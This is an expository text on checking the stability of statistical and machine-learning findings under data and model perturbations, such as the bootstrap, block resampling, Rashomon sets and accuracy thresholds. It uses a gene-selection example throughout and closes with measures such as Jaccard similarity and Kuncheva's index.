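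Smaller training sets also miss more real effects. Suppose the group selects a gene whenever its estimated effect is more than two standard errors above zero, and one gene's true effect is three standard errors in a study of 200. Studies of that size would select the gene 84% of the time. Samples of 100 would select it only 55% of the time, because the standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. A gene with twice the effect would still be selected in 99% of the smaller samples. Yu accepts this loss, but it means that a gene selected in only half of the subsamples may well be real. Subsamples containing 90% of the data would select the gene more often, but they would also more often select genes that made the original list by luck, because they would be nearly copies of the original data.

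*The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* measures the stability of gene lists under a "soft" perturbation, where the subsets overlap, and a "hard" one, where they have no patients in common. The paper points out that two subsets without common patients can each hold at most half of the data. Poor agreement under the hard perturbation can therefore come from the lack of overlap or from the smaller samples. An analyst can separate these causes by keeping each subset at 100 patients and varying only how many patients the two share.

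Findings are also less likely to be stable under a larger set of perturbations. Yu and Barter warn that the range of predictions widens as the analyst adds perturbations, so two methods can be compared only if both are tested with the same set. Yu and Kumbier argue that with too many perturbations, no finding would remain stable. They recommend choosing a few carefully and justifying each in writing, which is sensible but relies heavily on the analyst's honesty.

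### Rows that belong together

Suppose the group had instead taken ten blood samples from each of 50 patients, and that a gene's levels in two samples from the same patient have a correlation of 0.8. The table has 500 rows, but they give only as much information about the gene's average level as about 61 independent rows would. If the group bootstraps the rows, the average will vary only about a third as much as it should. Each patient will also appear in nearly every bootstrap sample, because the chance that 500 draws miss all ten of a given patient's rows is about 1 in 24,000.

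The group should draw whole patients instead, with all of their rows, because it could have recruited different patients but not individual rows. Resampling patients represents both the differences between people and the variation among each person's samples. It doesn't represent a different schedule of blood tests, and the estimated spread is unreliable when there are only a few patients.

An ordinary bootstrap copies some patients, so it creates rows that belong together even when the patients were independent. If the group draws a bootstrap sample and then runs 10-fold cross-validation inside it, about 59% of the test rows will have an exact copy in the training data. A method that predicts each patient's disease status from the most similar patient in the training data would then seem to be right about 80% of the time, even if the status were a coin toss unrelated to any gene.

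The damage is less obvious with the Lasso. When copies of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, overfitting looks like good prediction, so cross-validation will tend to choose too small a penalty and the gene lists will be too long. The analyst can prevent this by putting all copies of a patient in the same fold. For the final test of accuracy, it is safest to set the held-out patients aside before any resampling.

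### Data collected over time

Measurements taken close together in time usually resemble each other, so drawing them one by one gives the same false reassurance. Yu recommends the block bootstrap for time series. The analyst cuts the series into stretches of consecutive measurements, draws stretches with replacement, and joins them until the new series is as long as the original.

Block length strongly affects how much the resampled average varies. Take a long daily series in which the correlation between adjacent days is 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further day apart. If the analyst draws single days, the average of the resampled series will vary only about 23% as much as the average really would from one such series to another. This rises to about 54% with blocks of 7 days and about 84% with blocks of 30 days. Longer blocks keep more of the dependence, but there are fewer of them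 to draw from, so the estimate becomes noisier. It is worth trying several lengths before trusting the result.

A similar approach suits Yu's brain-imaging example, in which the experimenter could have scanned for ten minutes less. Deleting one continuous ten-minute stretch is much closer to shortening the session than deleting ten minutes' worth of measurements at random. Random deletion would change little, because most of the deleted measurements would have close neighbours that remained. Her models use film features from earlier moments, so an analyst should attach those features to each measurement before deleting the stretch. Otherwise, the measurements just after the gap will get features from an unrelated part of the film.

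Block resampling represents the chance variation of a process that keeps behaving the same way. It can't show what happens when the process changes. If a series contains only one epidemic, resampling can repeat or omit that epidemic but can't produce a different one.

### New hospitals and later periods

If the gene group wants to claim that its genes matter in other hospitals, it has to vary the hospital. If it has data on patients from several hospitals, it can leave out one hospital at a time, refit the model, and see whether the list of genes changes. Researchers with access to other data can replace the source entirely. Rewolinski and Yu give the example of using UK Biobank data in place of data from Japan's biobank (both are large collections of health and genetic records).

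The textbook's advice for testing predictions is to split the data according to how the model will be used: by time if it will be used on future cases, by group if it will be used on new groups, and at random if new cases will resemble the old ones. The same reasoning applies to refits. A team that expects its finding to hold over time should check whether it still holds when the model is refit without the most recent year of data, and also without the earliest.

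Leaving out a hospital represents differences in patients, equipment and medical practice, but only those that occur among the hospitals in the study. Four hospitals give only four refits, which is very little evidence about a fifth hospital. The effect of removing a hospital also depends on its size. If one hospital contributed 80 of the 200 patients, removing it would change the list even if its patients were typical. The group can check this by repeatedly removing 80 patients at random. If the list changes much more without the hospital than in these runs, the cause is probably something about the hospital other than its size.

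This may itself be a finding, since a gene could matter in one population and not in another. In that case, the group should keep the gene but narrow its claim.

### Measurement error

Even with the same patients, a second measurement would have given slightly different numbers. Adding random noise to the features represents this uncertainty if the noise is about as large as the measurement error. Repeated measurements are the best way to estimate that error.

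In the Ames example, Yu and Barter had no repeated measurements. They reasoned that a different person might have recorded a slightly different living area, so they added or subtracted up to 250 square feet for 30% of the houses. They chose 250 by intuition (it is about half the standard deviation of living area), and they describe the 30% as fairly arbitrary. Both numbers affect the result, because noise in a feature shrinks its fitted weight towards zero, here by roughly 2%. Adding noise of the same size to every house would have shrunk the weight by about 8%.

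This shrinkage points to a flaw in the method. The recorded areas already contain the assessors' errors, so perturbing them adds a second layer of error and makes them noisier than real records. If a laboratory has measured each blood sample twice, the analyst can avoid the problem by picking one of the two measurements at random for each patient. Differential privacy, which is on Yu and Kumbier's list of perturbations, is an unusual case because the noise distribution is known exactly. The US Census Bureau used it to protect people's privacy in the 2020 census, adding random noise from a published distribution, so anyone can work out how different the released counts might have been.

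Measurement error can change a gene ranking even when the patients stay the same. *A comprehensive sensitivity analysis of microarray breast cancer classification under feature variability* split each data set 50 times and made 50 versions of each training set with perturbed gene measurements. In data from Affymetrix chips, a common tool for measuring gene activity, the perturbations strongly affected the ranking of genes. Bootstrapping the patients would not have isolated this effect, because a patient's measurements stay the same each time the patient is drawn.

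Noise can also produce inputs that could never occur. Gene-sequencing machines count fragments, called reads. Bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 10 may suit a gene with 100 reads, but it gives a gene with 5 reads a negative count about 31% of the time. Replacing the negative counts with zeros also distorts the data, because it raises the gene's average from 5 to about 7. Independent noise can also break relationships between features, so that a house's total area no longer matches the areas of its floors. For counts, Allen and colleagues mention a better option called data thinning. One version keeps each read with a fixed probability, as if the laboratory had run the machine for less time, so it never gives a negative count.

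Independent noise also does not reproduce errors that measurements share. A badly calibrated machine may raise every reading taken on one day. To mimic that, the analyst has to shift all of that day's readings together.

### Alternative cleaned versions

Another competent analyst might have cleaned the raw data differently. In the study of children's head injuries, cleaning choices mattered about as much as resampling. Rewolinski and Yu recommend varying some of the main judgement calls in cleaning, keeping several cleaned versions of the data, and running the later analysis on each.

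The alternatives have to be defensible. In the head-injury data, the code 92 means "not applicable", whereas a blank usually means that somebody forgot to fill in the form. A child with no injury above the collarbone should have 92 in all six boxes for the injury's location. An analyst who treated every 92 as a missing value and filled in a typical answer would be inventing locations for injuries that never happened, so it doesn't matter whether a conclusion still holds after that mistake.

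Yu and Kumbier's best-known example involves both analysts' choices and coding errors. An influential economic analysis linked high public debt to low growth, and governments in Britain and elsewhere in Europe used it to support austerity. In 2014 Herndon, Ash and Pollin repeated the analysis and found selective exclusion of data, an unconventional weighting and coding errors. The conclusion no longer held once they had corrected all of these. A stability check could have varied the exclusions and the weights, but someone had to read the code to find the coding errors.

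In *Producing the Final Prediction Results*, Yu and Barter varied seven choices for the Ames data, such as how to fill in missing categories and whether to take the logarithm of the price, and obtained 336 versions of the training data. A random forest had predicted held-out prices best on their default version, but none of the ten most accurate fits across all the versions used one. All ten used a square root or logarithm of the price. A conclusion about which method suits these data would therefore have depended on a cleaning choice that most reports would mention briefly or not at all. In a second project, which predicted whether visitors to an online shop would buy something, the accuracy of the best fits hardly differed across 16 cleaned versions.

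If some versions drop rows, for example those with missing values, Yu and Barter advise comparing accuracy only on rows that all the versions share. Otherwise one version may look better because it removed the difficult cases. The percentage of versions that support a finding is also weak evidence for it, because that percentage depends on which options were included. Two of the three options for the Ames price were transformations, and adding a third would have raised the share of versions that transform the price without providing any new evidence for transforming it.

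Every cleaned version of the data describes the same houses or patients, so the analyst also has to resample within each version to include uncertainty about which ones were in the study.

### Synthetic data

Sometimes redrawing rows makes no sense. In an experiment with ten runs, each at a different dose, a bootstrap sample would omit the highest dose about 35% of the time, although the researchers would never have left it out. Only the random variation in the outcomes could have differed.

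For this situation, Yu suggests a bootstrap that generates new outcomes from a fitted model. In one common form, the analyst fits the model and records its residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted outcomes. The analyst then keeps every dose unchanged, adds a randomly chosen residual to each fitted value, and refits the model to the new outcomes. Repeating this many times shows how much the result varies with the noise. In fields with well-tested equations, Yu and Kumbier also allow synthetic data from simulations of the physical process.

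The weakness of synthetic data is that they all follow the model that generated them. In the Ames data, price rises along a curve with a house's quality score. If an analyst fitted a straight line and generated new prices from it, the relationship would be straight in every synthetic data set, and the refitted models would be very similar but have the wrong shape. Before using synthetic data, the analyst should check that they resemble the real data in the ways that matter for the conclusion. Reusing the residuals in random order also assumes that the noise is equally large at every dose, and a plot of the residuals can easily show if this is wrong.

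### Changing the training data or changing the input

All the perturbations so far change the training data, and the analyst then refits the model. Many studies of "stability" instead keep one fitted model and slightly change its input. Let $f_D$ be the model fitted to data set $D$. After refitting on a perturbed data set $D'$, the analyst compares $f_D(x)$ with $f_{D'}(x)$ for the same patient $x$. With an input perturbation, the analyst compares $f_D(x)$ with $f_D(x')$, where $x'$ is a slightly changed version of $x$.

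A model can pass either check and fail the other. Suppose a clinic fits a model to 20 patients, half of whom have a disease, and the model predicts a 50% risk for every new patient. Changing a patient's features doesn't change the prediction, but fitting the model to another 20 patients could easily have given 40% or 60%. Now suppose a model fitted to a million patients recommends a test for anyone whose temperature is at least 38.0 °C. Refits may all give the same threshold, but a patient at 37.9 °C gets a different recommendation if the thermometer reads slightly high.

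Refitting is the relevant check for the gene group, which wants to know whether other data would have led to the same genes. A hospital that already uses a fixed model has more reason to worry about changes in the inputs. The term "data perturbation" covers both, since Yu and Kumbier's list includes the bootstrap as well as adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to fool a neural network.

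Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, warn of the same confusion in work on image classifiers. They divided the training images into folds, trained one network for each fold, leaving that fold out, and compared the networks' explanations of the same image. They call this algorithmic stability, and note that it is unrelated to what others call the "stability" of an explanation. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, describe several definitions of that second kind, which require similar inputs to have similar explanations. They also study variation that occurs without any perturbation, because some explanation methods use random sampling and can give different answers for the same model and input.

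Fel and colleagues compare two networks' explanations of an image only if one of the networks was trained without it. Two networks trained on the same image may agree on it trivially, especially if they overfit, and with ten folds, 36 of the 45 pairs of networks have both trained on any given image. This precaution is useful well beyond images. The gene group would face the same problem if it compared its refits' predictions for the original 200 patients. It would be fairer to compare predictions for patients whose data were not used to fit any of the models.

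## Choosing which models to vary, and excluding inaccurate ones

The gene group chose the Lasso, but another competent team might have fitted a random forest to data from the same 200 patients, or used the Lasso with a smaller penalty. Model perturbations represent these alternatives. Some will predict too badly to be worth interpreting, and those need to be excluded.

### From the random seed to the explanation method

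The table lists model perturbations from narrow to broad. The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices.

| What varies | Example for the gene group | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The same forest with another seed | Would rerunning the code give the same genes? |
| Tuning settings | Several penalties with nearly equal cross-validation error | Do the genes depend on one setting? |
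| Randomized penalties | A slightly different penalty for each gene | Would a gene still win if a rival had a small advantage? |
| Model architecture | Networks with two or three hidden layers | Do the genes depend on one design? |
| Learning algorithm | The Lasso, a random forest, gradient boosting | Would someone who prefers another method find the same genes? |
| Explanation method | Another importance score for the same forest | Do the genes depend on how the score defines "important"? |

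The seed is the easiest of these to vary, but stability across seeds means little. For one data set and one penalty, the Lasso almost always has a single solution, so the seed can only matter indirectly, for example by changing how cross-validation divides the patients. In a random forest, the seed decides which patients and genes each tree uses, but averaging over many trees removes most of its effect. A forest of 10,000 trees will give almost the same importance scores under every seed, even with only 30 patients. A second sample of 30 patients could still easily give different scores.

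An experiment in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) illustrates the problem. It compared feature rankings on 20 data sets using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. Two models trained with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, always gave identical rankings under different random seeds. The rankings from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average rank correlation of only 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Thackshanaramana concludes that randomness in training explains none of this disagreement. But the models used default settings, and by default XGBoost trains every tree on all the rows and features, so changing the seed had almost no effect on training.

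Neural networks depend more on the seed, which usually controls several things at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these by training pools of 100 networks and varying only one thing within each pool: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout (which switches off random units during training). On three tabular data sets, the starting weights mattered most. When everything varied together, the results were mostly similar to those from varying the starting weights alone. An analyst who fixed the starting weights and reshuffled the data would have underestimated the variation.

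Varying the seed still leaves out much of what analysts choose. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) measured how well language models kept their training emails private, and found that the scores varied about half as much between seeds as between tuning settings. Privacy is quite different from feature importance, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio for gene lists, but it would be rash to assume that varying the seed captures the effect of tuning.

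Randomized penalties serve more to test stability than to fit a final model. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed them along with their subsampling method. Suppose that two genes have a correlation of 0.99 and that the ordinary Lasso happens to pick the first. If each run multiplies each gene's penalty by a random number between 1 and 2, the Lasso will tend to pick whichever gene has the smaller penalty in that run, so it will pick each about half the time. The group would learn, without removing any patients, that the two genes are interchangeable.

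Changing the algorithm tests more, because different algorithms can represent different relationships. A linear model gives each gene a constant effect, while a random forest can capture an effect that one gene has only when another is active. Rewolinski and Yu suggest using algorithms of different complexity, such as a random forest and a deep network. They also count changing the importance measure as a perturbation. This needs care, because popular explanation methods often give conflicting results for the same fitted model, and those results may all be correct if the methods define importance differently.

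### Stable but wrong

A constant prediction is perfectly stable but useless, as is a Lasso with a penalty so large that it selects no genes in any refit. Analysts seldom report such models, but a model can also consistently select real features and still miss the most important one.

Suppose that the severity of a disease depends on two uncorrelated genes:

$$Y = A^2 + 0.3B + \text{noise}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ have bell-shaped distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.5. Both very low and very high activity of gene A make the disease worse. The best straight line through this U-shaped relation is flat, so a linear model gives gene A a weight of about 0. With 10,000 patients and a penalty that removes weights smaller than about 0.15, nearly every Lasso refit selects gene B and leaves out gene A. More patients would only make this result more stable. Yet gene A accounts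 for about 77% of the variation in severity, and gene B for about 3%.

Allen and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, and add that two methods may each give stable conclusions that are completely different. A prediction check would catch the failure here, because the Lasso explains about 3% of the variation in held-out patients, which is too little to justify interpreting the model.

The check is less reliable when a linear model can predict well from other features. If we add a third gene, independent of the others, with a weight of 3, the Lasso explains 78% of the variation. That seems accurate enough, but the Lasso still misses gene A in nearly every refit. A model that could follow the curve would explain up to 96%. The group would notice that gap if someone had fitted such a model, but if every candidate is linear, they will all pass the check and miss gene A.

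Individual predictions can also be stable but wrong. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each combination of medical data set and network design. All the networks gave some chest X-rays the same wrong label, although they performed about as well as published networks. Comparing the networks with one another could not have revealed these errors, since the networks presumably shared whatever caused them.

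Some evidence suggests that accuracy and stability rise together. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, trained models on smaller and smaller shares of 25 data sets and bootstrapped each share 200 times. Feature rankings agreed more when the models were more accurate. But Liu and Udell lowered accuracy by removing training data, which makes rankings less stable anyway, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of having less data. They also suggest that when all models are inaccurate, XGBoost with SHAP may give the most trustworthy interpretations, partly because its rankings were the most stable. That seems risky, because a poor model's rankings may be stable but wrong. It would be safer to interpret nothing until a better model is available.

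### Setting the threshold

Yu and Kumbier write the prediction check as a rule for reducing the set of methods $\Lambda$ to a smaller set:

$$\Lambda^* = \{\lambda \in \Lambda : \ell(h^{(\lambda)}, x, y) < \tau\}$$

Here $h^{(\lambda)}$ is the model that method $\lambda$ produces, $\ell$ is its error on data that it was not fitted to, and $\tau$ is the threshold. They suggest setting $\tau$ by an accepted baseline, by keeping the best $k$ models, or by keeping every model whose accuracy is close to the best. The choice can decide which kinds of model remain. Suppose the gene group fits six models to half of its patients and tests them on the other 100, with these invented results:

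| Model | Mistakes on 100 patients | Beats a clinical score with 15 mistakes | Among the best three | Within four mistakes of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random forest | 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural network | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ridge regression | 13 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lasso | 14 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Single decision tree | 21 | No | No | No |

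Keeping the best three models, or allowing a margin of two mistakes, would remove both linear models, including the Lasso that produced the group's original gene list.

Requiring models to beat a baseline is the easiest rule to defend to outsiders, because it keeps only models that improve on what doctors already use. If no model beats the baseline, that is also useful to know. But an old or undemanding baseline admits models that are clearly worse than the best available.

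Keeping the best $k$ models always leaves $k$ of them, however bad they are, and they can all be near-copies of one forest. It is still much better than keeping only the best one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features using the 10,000 best small decision trees for each data set, then tried to reproduce the rankings with fewer trees. On a set of bank data, the best tree gave a ranking that had a correlation of −0.22 with the full one, which is slightly worse than having no guide. The best 100 trees raised the correlation to 0.64 and gave the same top five features. On diabetes data, the best tree alone reached 0.71, but an analyst with only one tree would not know whether its ranking was close to the full one.

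A margin around the best model's performance adapts to the difficulty of the problem, but its width can greatly change how many models remain. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) examines models that predict when machines will fail. For one of its data sets, widening the margin from 0.01 to 0.10 increased the number of models from one to 11,328.

One way to choose the margin is to ask what loss of accuracy would make no practical difference. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, also plotted how many statements about feature importance all the accepted models agreed on, a number that fell as the margin widened. For a data set of house prices, they chose an extra error of $200, which is trivial when most prices are between $50,000 and $500,000. This was near a bend in the curve, chosen so that a slightly wider margin wouldn't overturn their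 conclusions. An analyst can also use such a plot to pick the margin at which a favourite finding survives, so analysts should decide on the acceptable loss before looking at the plot.

Lockfisch and colleagues instead kept every model that they couldn't statistically distinguish from the best. They computed a 95% confidence interval for each model's error rate and rejected a model only if its interval lay entirely above the best model's. With 3,421 test images of blood cells, the best network of one design had an error rate of 0.6%, and the cut-off was 1.3%. With only 156 breast ultrasound images, the best network of another design had an error rate of 9.6%, and the cut-off was 21.8%. For the gene group's 100 patients, the same rule would keep any model that made up to 25 mistakes, including the single tree.

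Failing to detect a difference in a small sample doesn't show that two models are equally good, so this rule is most lenient when the analyst has the least data. Checking whether the models err on the same patients detects differences between them better. Lockfisch and colleagues also ran such a test. For one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best under this test, whereas the interval rule had kept almost all of them.

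There is a reason to be somewhat generous, however. A good model can have bad luck in a finite sample. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) derives a bound on this risk. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the cut-off in the sample is $d$ higher than the one the analyst would use with unlimited data, then the chance of wrongly excluding a given good model is at most

$$\frac{1}{4nd^2}$$

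where $n$ is the number of observations. With 10,000 patients and $d = 0.05$, this is 1%. With 100 patients it is 100%, so the bound offers no protection. The chance of losing at least one of several good models can be higher, and the paper multiplies the bound by their number.

For most analyses, it seems best to require both a baseline and a margin, and then to repeat the check with a slightly narrower and a slightly wider margin. The baseline excludes bad models even when every candidate is bad, and the margin excludes models that are clearly worse than another candidate.

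### Which data to use for the check

If the group will report how accurately its model predicts, it should screen the models by cross-validation on the training data and save the test patients for the final evaluation. Choosing a model by its results on the test patients makes its error look too low. Suppose 20 models all have a true error rate of 15% and make independent mistakes. On 100 test patients, the lowest observed error will average about 9% by chance. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

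The ranking of good models also predicts their future accuracy poorly. In Lockfisch and colleagues' study, networks that did well on the validation images (those used to choose a model) often did worse than others on the test images.

If the group wants to report a list of genes, Yu and Kumbier allow it to screen models on the held-out test data, using the test patients only to confirm that the models are accurate enough to interpret. But the group can't also report the passing models' accuracy on those patients as an unbiased estimate. If it used all 200 patients to choose the genes before splitting the data, the check is invalid, because the genes were partly chosen to fit the test patients.

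The threshold can be chosen using the training data. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) suggests fitting models on one part of the data and using the other to find the margin at which their combined predictions are most accurate. In its example, accuracy peaked at a margin of 0.016, and it recommends choosing a margin slightly wider than the peak. This makes sense for a team that will use the combined predictions, but the most accurate combination may leave out models that a team interpreting genes should consider.

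### The Rashomon effect

Many models usually pass the accuracy check. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error.

For linear regression, Laberge and colleagues give a formula for the whole set. If the features are centred, the intercept stays fixed and $\hat\beta$ holds the best weights, the set contains all weights $\beta$ for which

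$$(\beta - \hat\beta)'\,\Sigma\,(\beta - \hat\beta) \le m$$

where $m$ is the margin in mean squared error and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The left side is the mean squared prediction gap between the two models. Take the two genes with correlation 0.99, and suppose that the best weights are (1, 1) and the noise variance is 1. A margin of 0.02, or 2% of the error, admits both (2, 0) and (0, 2), so some good models ignore the first gene and others ignore the second. But if both weights rise or fall together, their sum can only range from about 1.86 to 2.14. All the good models agree closely on the combined effect.

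Most kinds of model have no such formula. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that programs can list the complete set for small decision trees and rule sets, but other kinds usually require sampling. For neural networks, researchers often train the same design many times and keep the accurate networks. This finds only the models that one training procedure tends to reach. Fifty networks that differ by seed may all rely on a feature that an equally accurate network of another design does not use.

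The size of the set is also a bad measure of disagreement. Apicella and colleagues counted how many of their 100 networks came within a given margin of the best, then measured the share of test cases on which at least two of those networks predicted different classes. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks in the set but produced more disagreement, even though adding networks to a set can never reduce that share. On tabular data, varying the starting weights also generally gave the least overlap between the networks' most important features. The differences were smaller on images.

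*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) explains why models in such a set disagree about features. It collected 1,000 nearly optimal logistic regressions on simulated data, each limited to ten of 1,000 features. The features that appeared most often largely matched those of the best model, except that feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600. The two were highly correlated and received similar importance scores, so they seem to have been nearly interchangeable, which the best model alone would not have shown.

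*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that if two features are correlated and the training involves randomness, the same algorithm can produce one model that ranks the first feature higher and another that ranks the second higher. The exceptions are methods that always return a single model and methods with a built-in preference for certain features. The theorem shows that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common, so analysts still have to count how often they occur. For example, a method might rank gene A above gene B in 99 runs out of 100.

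Laberge and colleagues propose keeping only the statements on which all models in a set of good models agree. They trained five small networks on simulated data in which the first two features had exactly the same effect. For one input, four networks ranked the second feature above the first. The fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked them the other way. Averaging the predictions or the ranks also ranked the second feature higher, which was an accident of training. An analyst who required all five networks to agree would rank both features above the third but would not rank them against each other.

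### Combining runs fairly

If the group still wants to summarize many runs, it needs a common scale, because lasso weights and forest scores are in different units. Dividing each list by its largest value doesn't make them comparable, because the scores still measure different things.

Allen and colleagues recommend importance scores that work the same way for every model. One such score is the rise in a model's error when a gene's values are shuffled among held-out patients. If shuffling gene A raises the Lasso's error by two percentage points and the forest's by five, the two increases can be compared. Each score still measures how much a model relies on a gene, so the importance of two genes with nearly identical values may be split between them or assigned to only one.

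Ranks and top-five lists are simpler, but they don't show how large the differences are. A gene ranked second may be nearly as useful as the first, or only the best of many useless ones.

How the models are weighted matters just as much. Suppose the group fits nine variants of a random forest and one linear model, and all nine forests choose gene A while the linear model rejects it. Gene A scores 90% if each run counts equally, but 50% if each model family does. Adding ninety more forests that choose gene A would raise the per-run score to 99% without testing another model family.

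Thackshanaramana's main experiment has a milder version of this problem. It compared SHAP rankings from four tree-based methods and logistic regression, using only cases for which all five predicted the same outcome. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for the six pairs of tree-based methods and 0.42 for the four pairs that included logistic regression, so the overall average was 0.57. Comparing only one tree-based method with logistic regression would have given about 0.42. Excluding less accurate models would also have changed the result. Logistic regression was 79.2% accurate on average, against 82.7% for XGBoost, so a rule excluding models whose average accuracy was more than two percentage points below XGBoost's would have removed it, along with all the disagreement between tree-based and linear models.

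Giving every family equal weight is usually fairer, but it requires deciding what counts as a family. Gradient boosting and random forests both use trees, so they might count as one family or two. In the same experiment, three boosting programs had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 with one another and about 0.6 with the random forest, which is a reasonable but not decisive argument for treating the forest separately. Showing the results for each family before combining them is safer. Readers can then see that every forest chose gene A and the linear model didn't, which is more useful than a combined figure of either 90% or 50%.

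The weights could also depend on accuracy. Yu and Kumbier suggest using accuracy to rank how much to trust each model's results when those results are reported separately. But among models that have passed the accuracy check, small differences in accuracy are often due to chance, and weighting heavily by them would bring back the habit of trusting only the most accurate model.

### When full agreement is too strict

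Requiring every model to agree protects against false findings, as Yu and Kumbier note, but it also discards true ones. If five independent methods each have a 90% chance of detecting a real gene, all five will detect it only 59% of the time. The requirement becomes stricter as the number of runs grows. A gene that each run selects with 99% probability has only about a 5% chance of being selected in all of 300 independent runs.

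It is also too strict when one of the models couldn't have found the effect. The linear model in the earlier example would always reject gene A, whose effect is U-shaped, however strong the evidence from other models. Its rejection shows that the relation isn't a straight line, which a plot of severity against gene A would confirm. The group should set aside a model's result for this reason only if it can show that the model couldn't have found the effect. Otherwise it could dismiss any model that disagreed with the others.

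When two genes are near-copies of each other, good models can divide the credit between them in every possible way. Neither gene will then pass a rule that requires all models to agree, even though every model needs at least one of them. The analyst should instead check whether every model uses some gene from the pair. Laberge and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their house-price data by keeping only one feature from each highly correlated pair before fitting any models. That makes agreement easier to reach, but the remaining feature then also represents those that were dropped, and the analyst has to remember this when calling it important.

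When follow-up experiments are cheap, the group could reasonably accept a gene if most runs in at least two model families select it, and also test the genes on which the families disagree.

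## Choosing a stability measure

After the refits, the gene group has hundreds of models or gene lists and needs to summarize how much they differ. The right measure depends on the target, and every common measure leaves something out.

| Target | Common measures | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted values | Variance across fits, alone or relative to the signal | A few patients with very unstable predictions |
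| Predicted classes | Share of cases whose class changes | Changes in risk that don't cross the cut-off |
| Weights or importance scores | Standard deviation across fits, agreement of sign | Agreement that comes only from shared data |
| Selected features | Selection frequency, Jaccard similarity, Kuncheva's index | The order of the features, and swaps between near-copies |
| Rankings | Average overlap, Kendall's tau | How far apart the scores are |

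### Predictions

Let $f_b(x_i)$ be the prediction of fit $b$ for patient $i$, and let $\bar f(x_i)$ be the average over all $B$ fits. The variance across fits for that patient is

$$V_i = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(f_b(x_i)-\bar f(x_i)\right)^2$$

The average of $V_i$ over all patients is half the mean squared prediction gap between two fits. The gene models with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) had a mean squared gap of 0.08, so their average variance is 0.04. Its square root, 0.2, is in the same units as the outcome, which makes it easier to explain to a doctor.

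Whether 0.2 is small depends on how much the predictions differ from patient to patient. The analyst can therefore divide the variance by the size of the signal:

$$\frac{\sum_i V_i}{\sum_i \left(\bar f(x_i)-m\right)^2}$$

Here $m$ is the average of all the predictions. For the two gene models this ratio is about 0.01, which means that the disagreement between fits is about 1% of the variation between patients. Lim and Yu's "estimation stability" is a ratio of this kind. Subtracting $m$ is important because a large average can hide instability. Suppose a model predicts body temperature, and its predictions vary by about 0.5 °C between patients and also by about 0.5 °C between fits. The ratio is 1, so the predictions are very unstable. Without subtracting the average of 37 °C, the ratio would be about 0.0002, and the model would look stable.

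For predicted classes, the simplest measure is the share of patients whose class differs between two fits, averaged over all pairs of fits. Some studies, including one by Apicella and colleagues, instead count every patient whose class differs between any two fits. That count tends to rise with the number of fits, so it can be compared between two studies only if they used the same number. For example, a patient whose class flips in 1% of fits has a 63% chance of at least one flip in 100 independent fits.

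Rare outcomes make both shares look small. If two fits each label 2% of patients as ill but pick entirely different patients, they still agree on 96% of all patients. It helps to compute agreement only among the patients whom at least one fit labelled as ill. In this example, that agreement is zero.

### Weights and importance scores

After putting the features on a common scale, the analyst can report each weight's standard deviation across fits and the share of fits in which the weight has its more common sign. Scientists often care most about the sign, since it shows, for example, whether higher activity of a gene goes with more or less disease. With the Lasso, the analyst should count zeros separately, because a weight that is positive in 60 fits and zero in 40 is quite different from one that is positive in 60 and negative in 40.

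Agreement of sign is weaker evidence than it seems. If a gene has nothing to do with the disease, its estimated weight in the group's 200 patients will still be slightly above or below zero by chance, and bootstrap refits will scatter around that estimate rather than around zero. If the estimate is one standard error above zero, about 84% of the refits will give a positive weight. Across many irrelevant genes, in a regression without a penalty, the average agreement is 75%, and one gene in twenty reaches 97.5%. If the group tested 5,000 irrelevant genes one at a time, about 250 of them would have the same sign in at least 97.5% of refits.

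### Selected features

The basic measure for a single gene is its selection frequency, the share of refits that select it. To compare whole lists, many analysts use Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two top-five lists that share three genes contain seven different genes between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

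That value doesn't depend on how many genes the method could have chosen from. With 5,000 candidates, sharing three out of five would be an extraordinary coincidence. With eight candidates, two lists drawn at random share 3.125 genes on average. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrected for this by comparing the observed overlap with the overlap expected by chance. If two lists of length $k$ share $r$ of $p$ candidate features, her index is

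$$I = \frac{r - k^2/p}{k - k^2/p}$$

The expected overlap is $k^2/p$, because each of the $k$ features in one list has probability $k/p$ of being in the other. The index is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. With 20 candidates, the expected overlap is 1.25, and the index for the two lists is 1.75/3.75, or 0.47. With eight candidates, the index is −0.07, which is no better than chance. For more than two lists, Kuncheva averages the index over all pairs.

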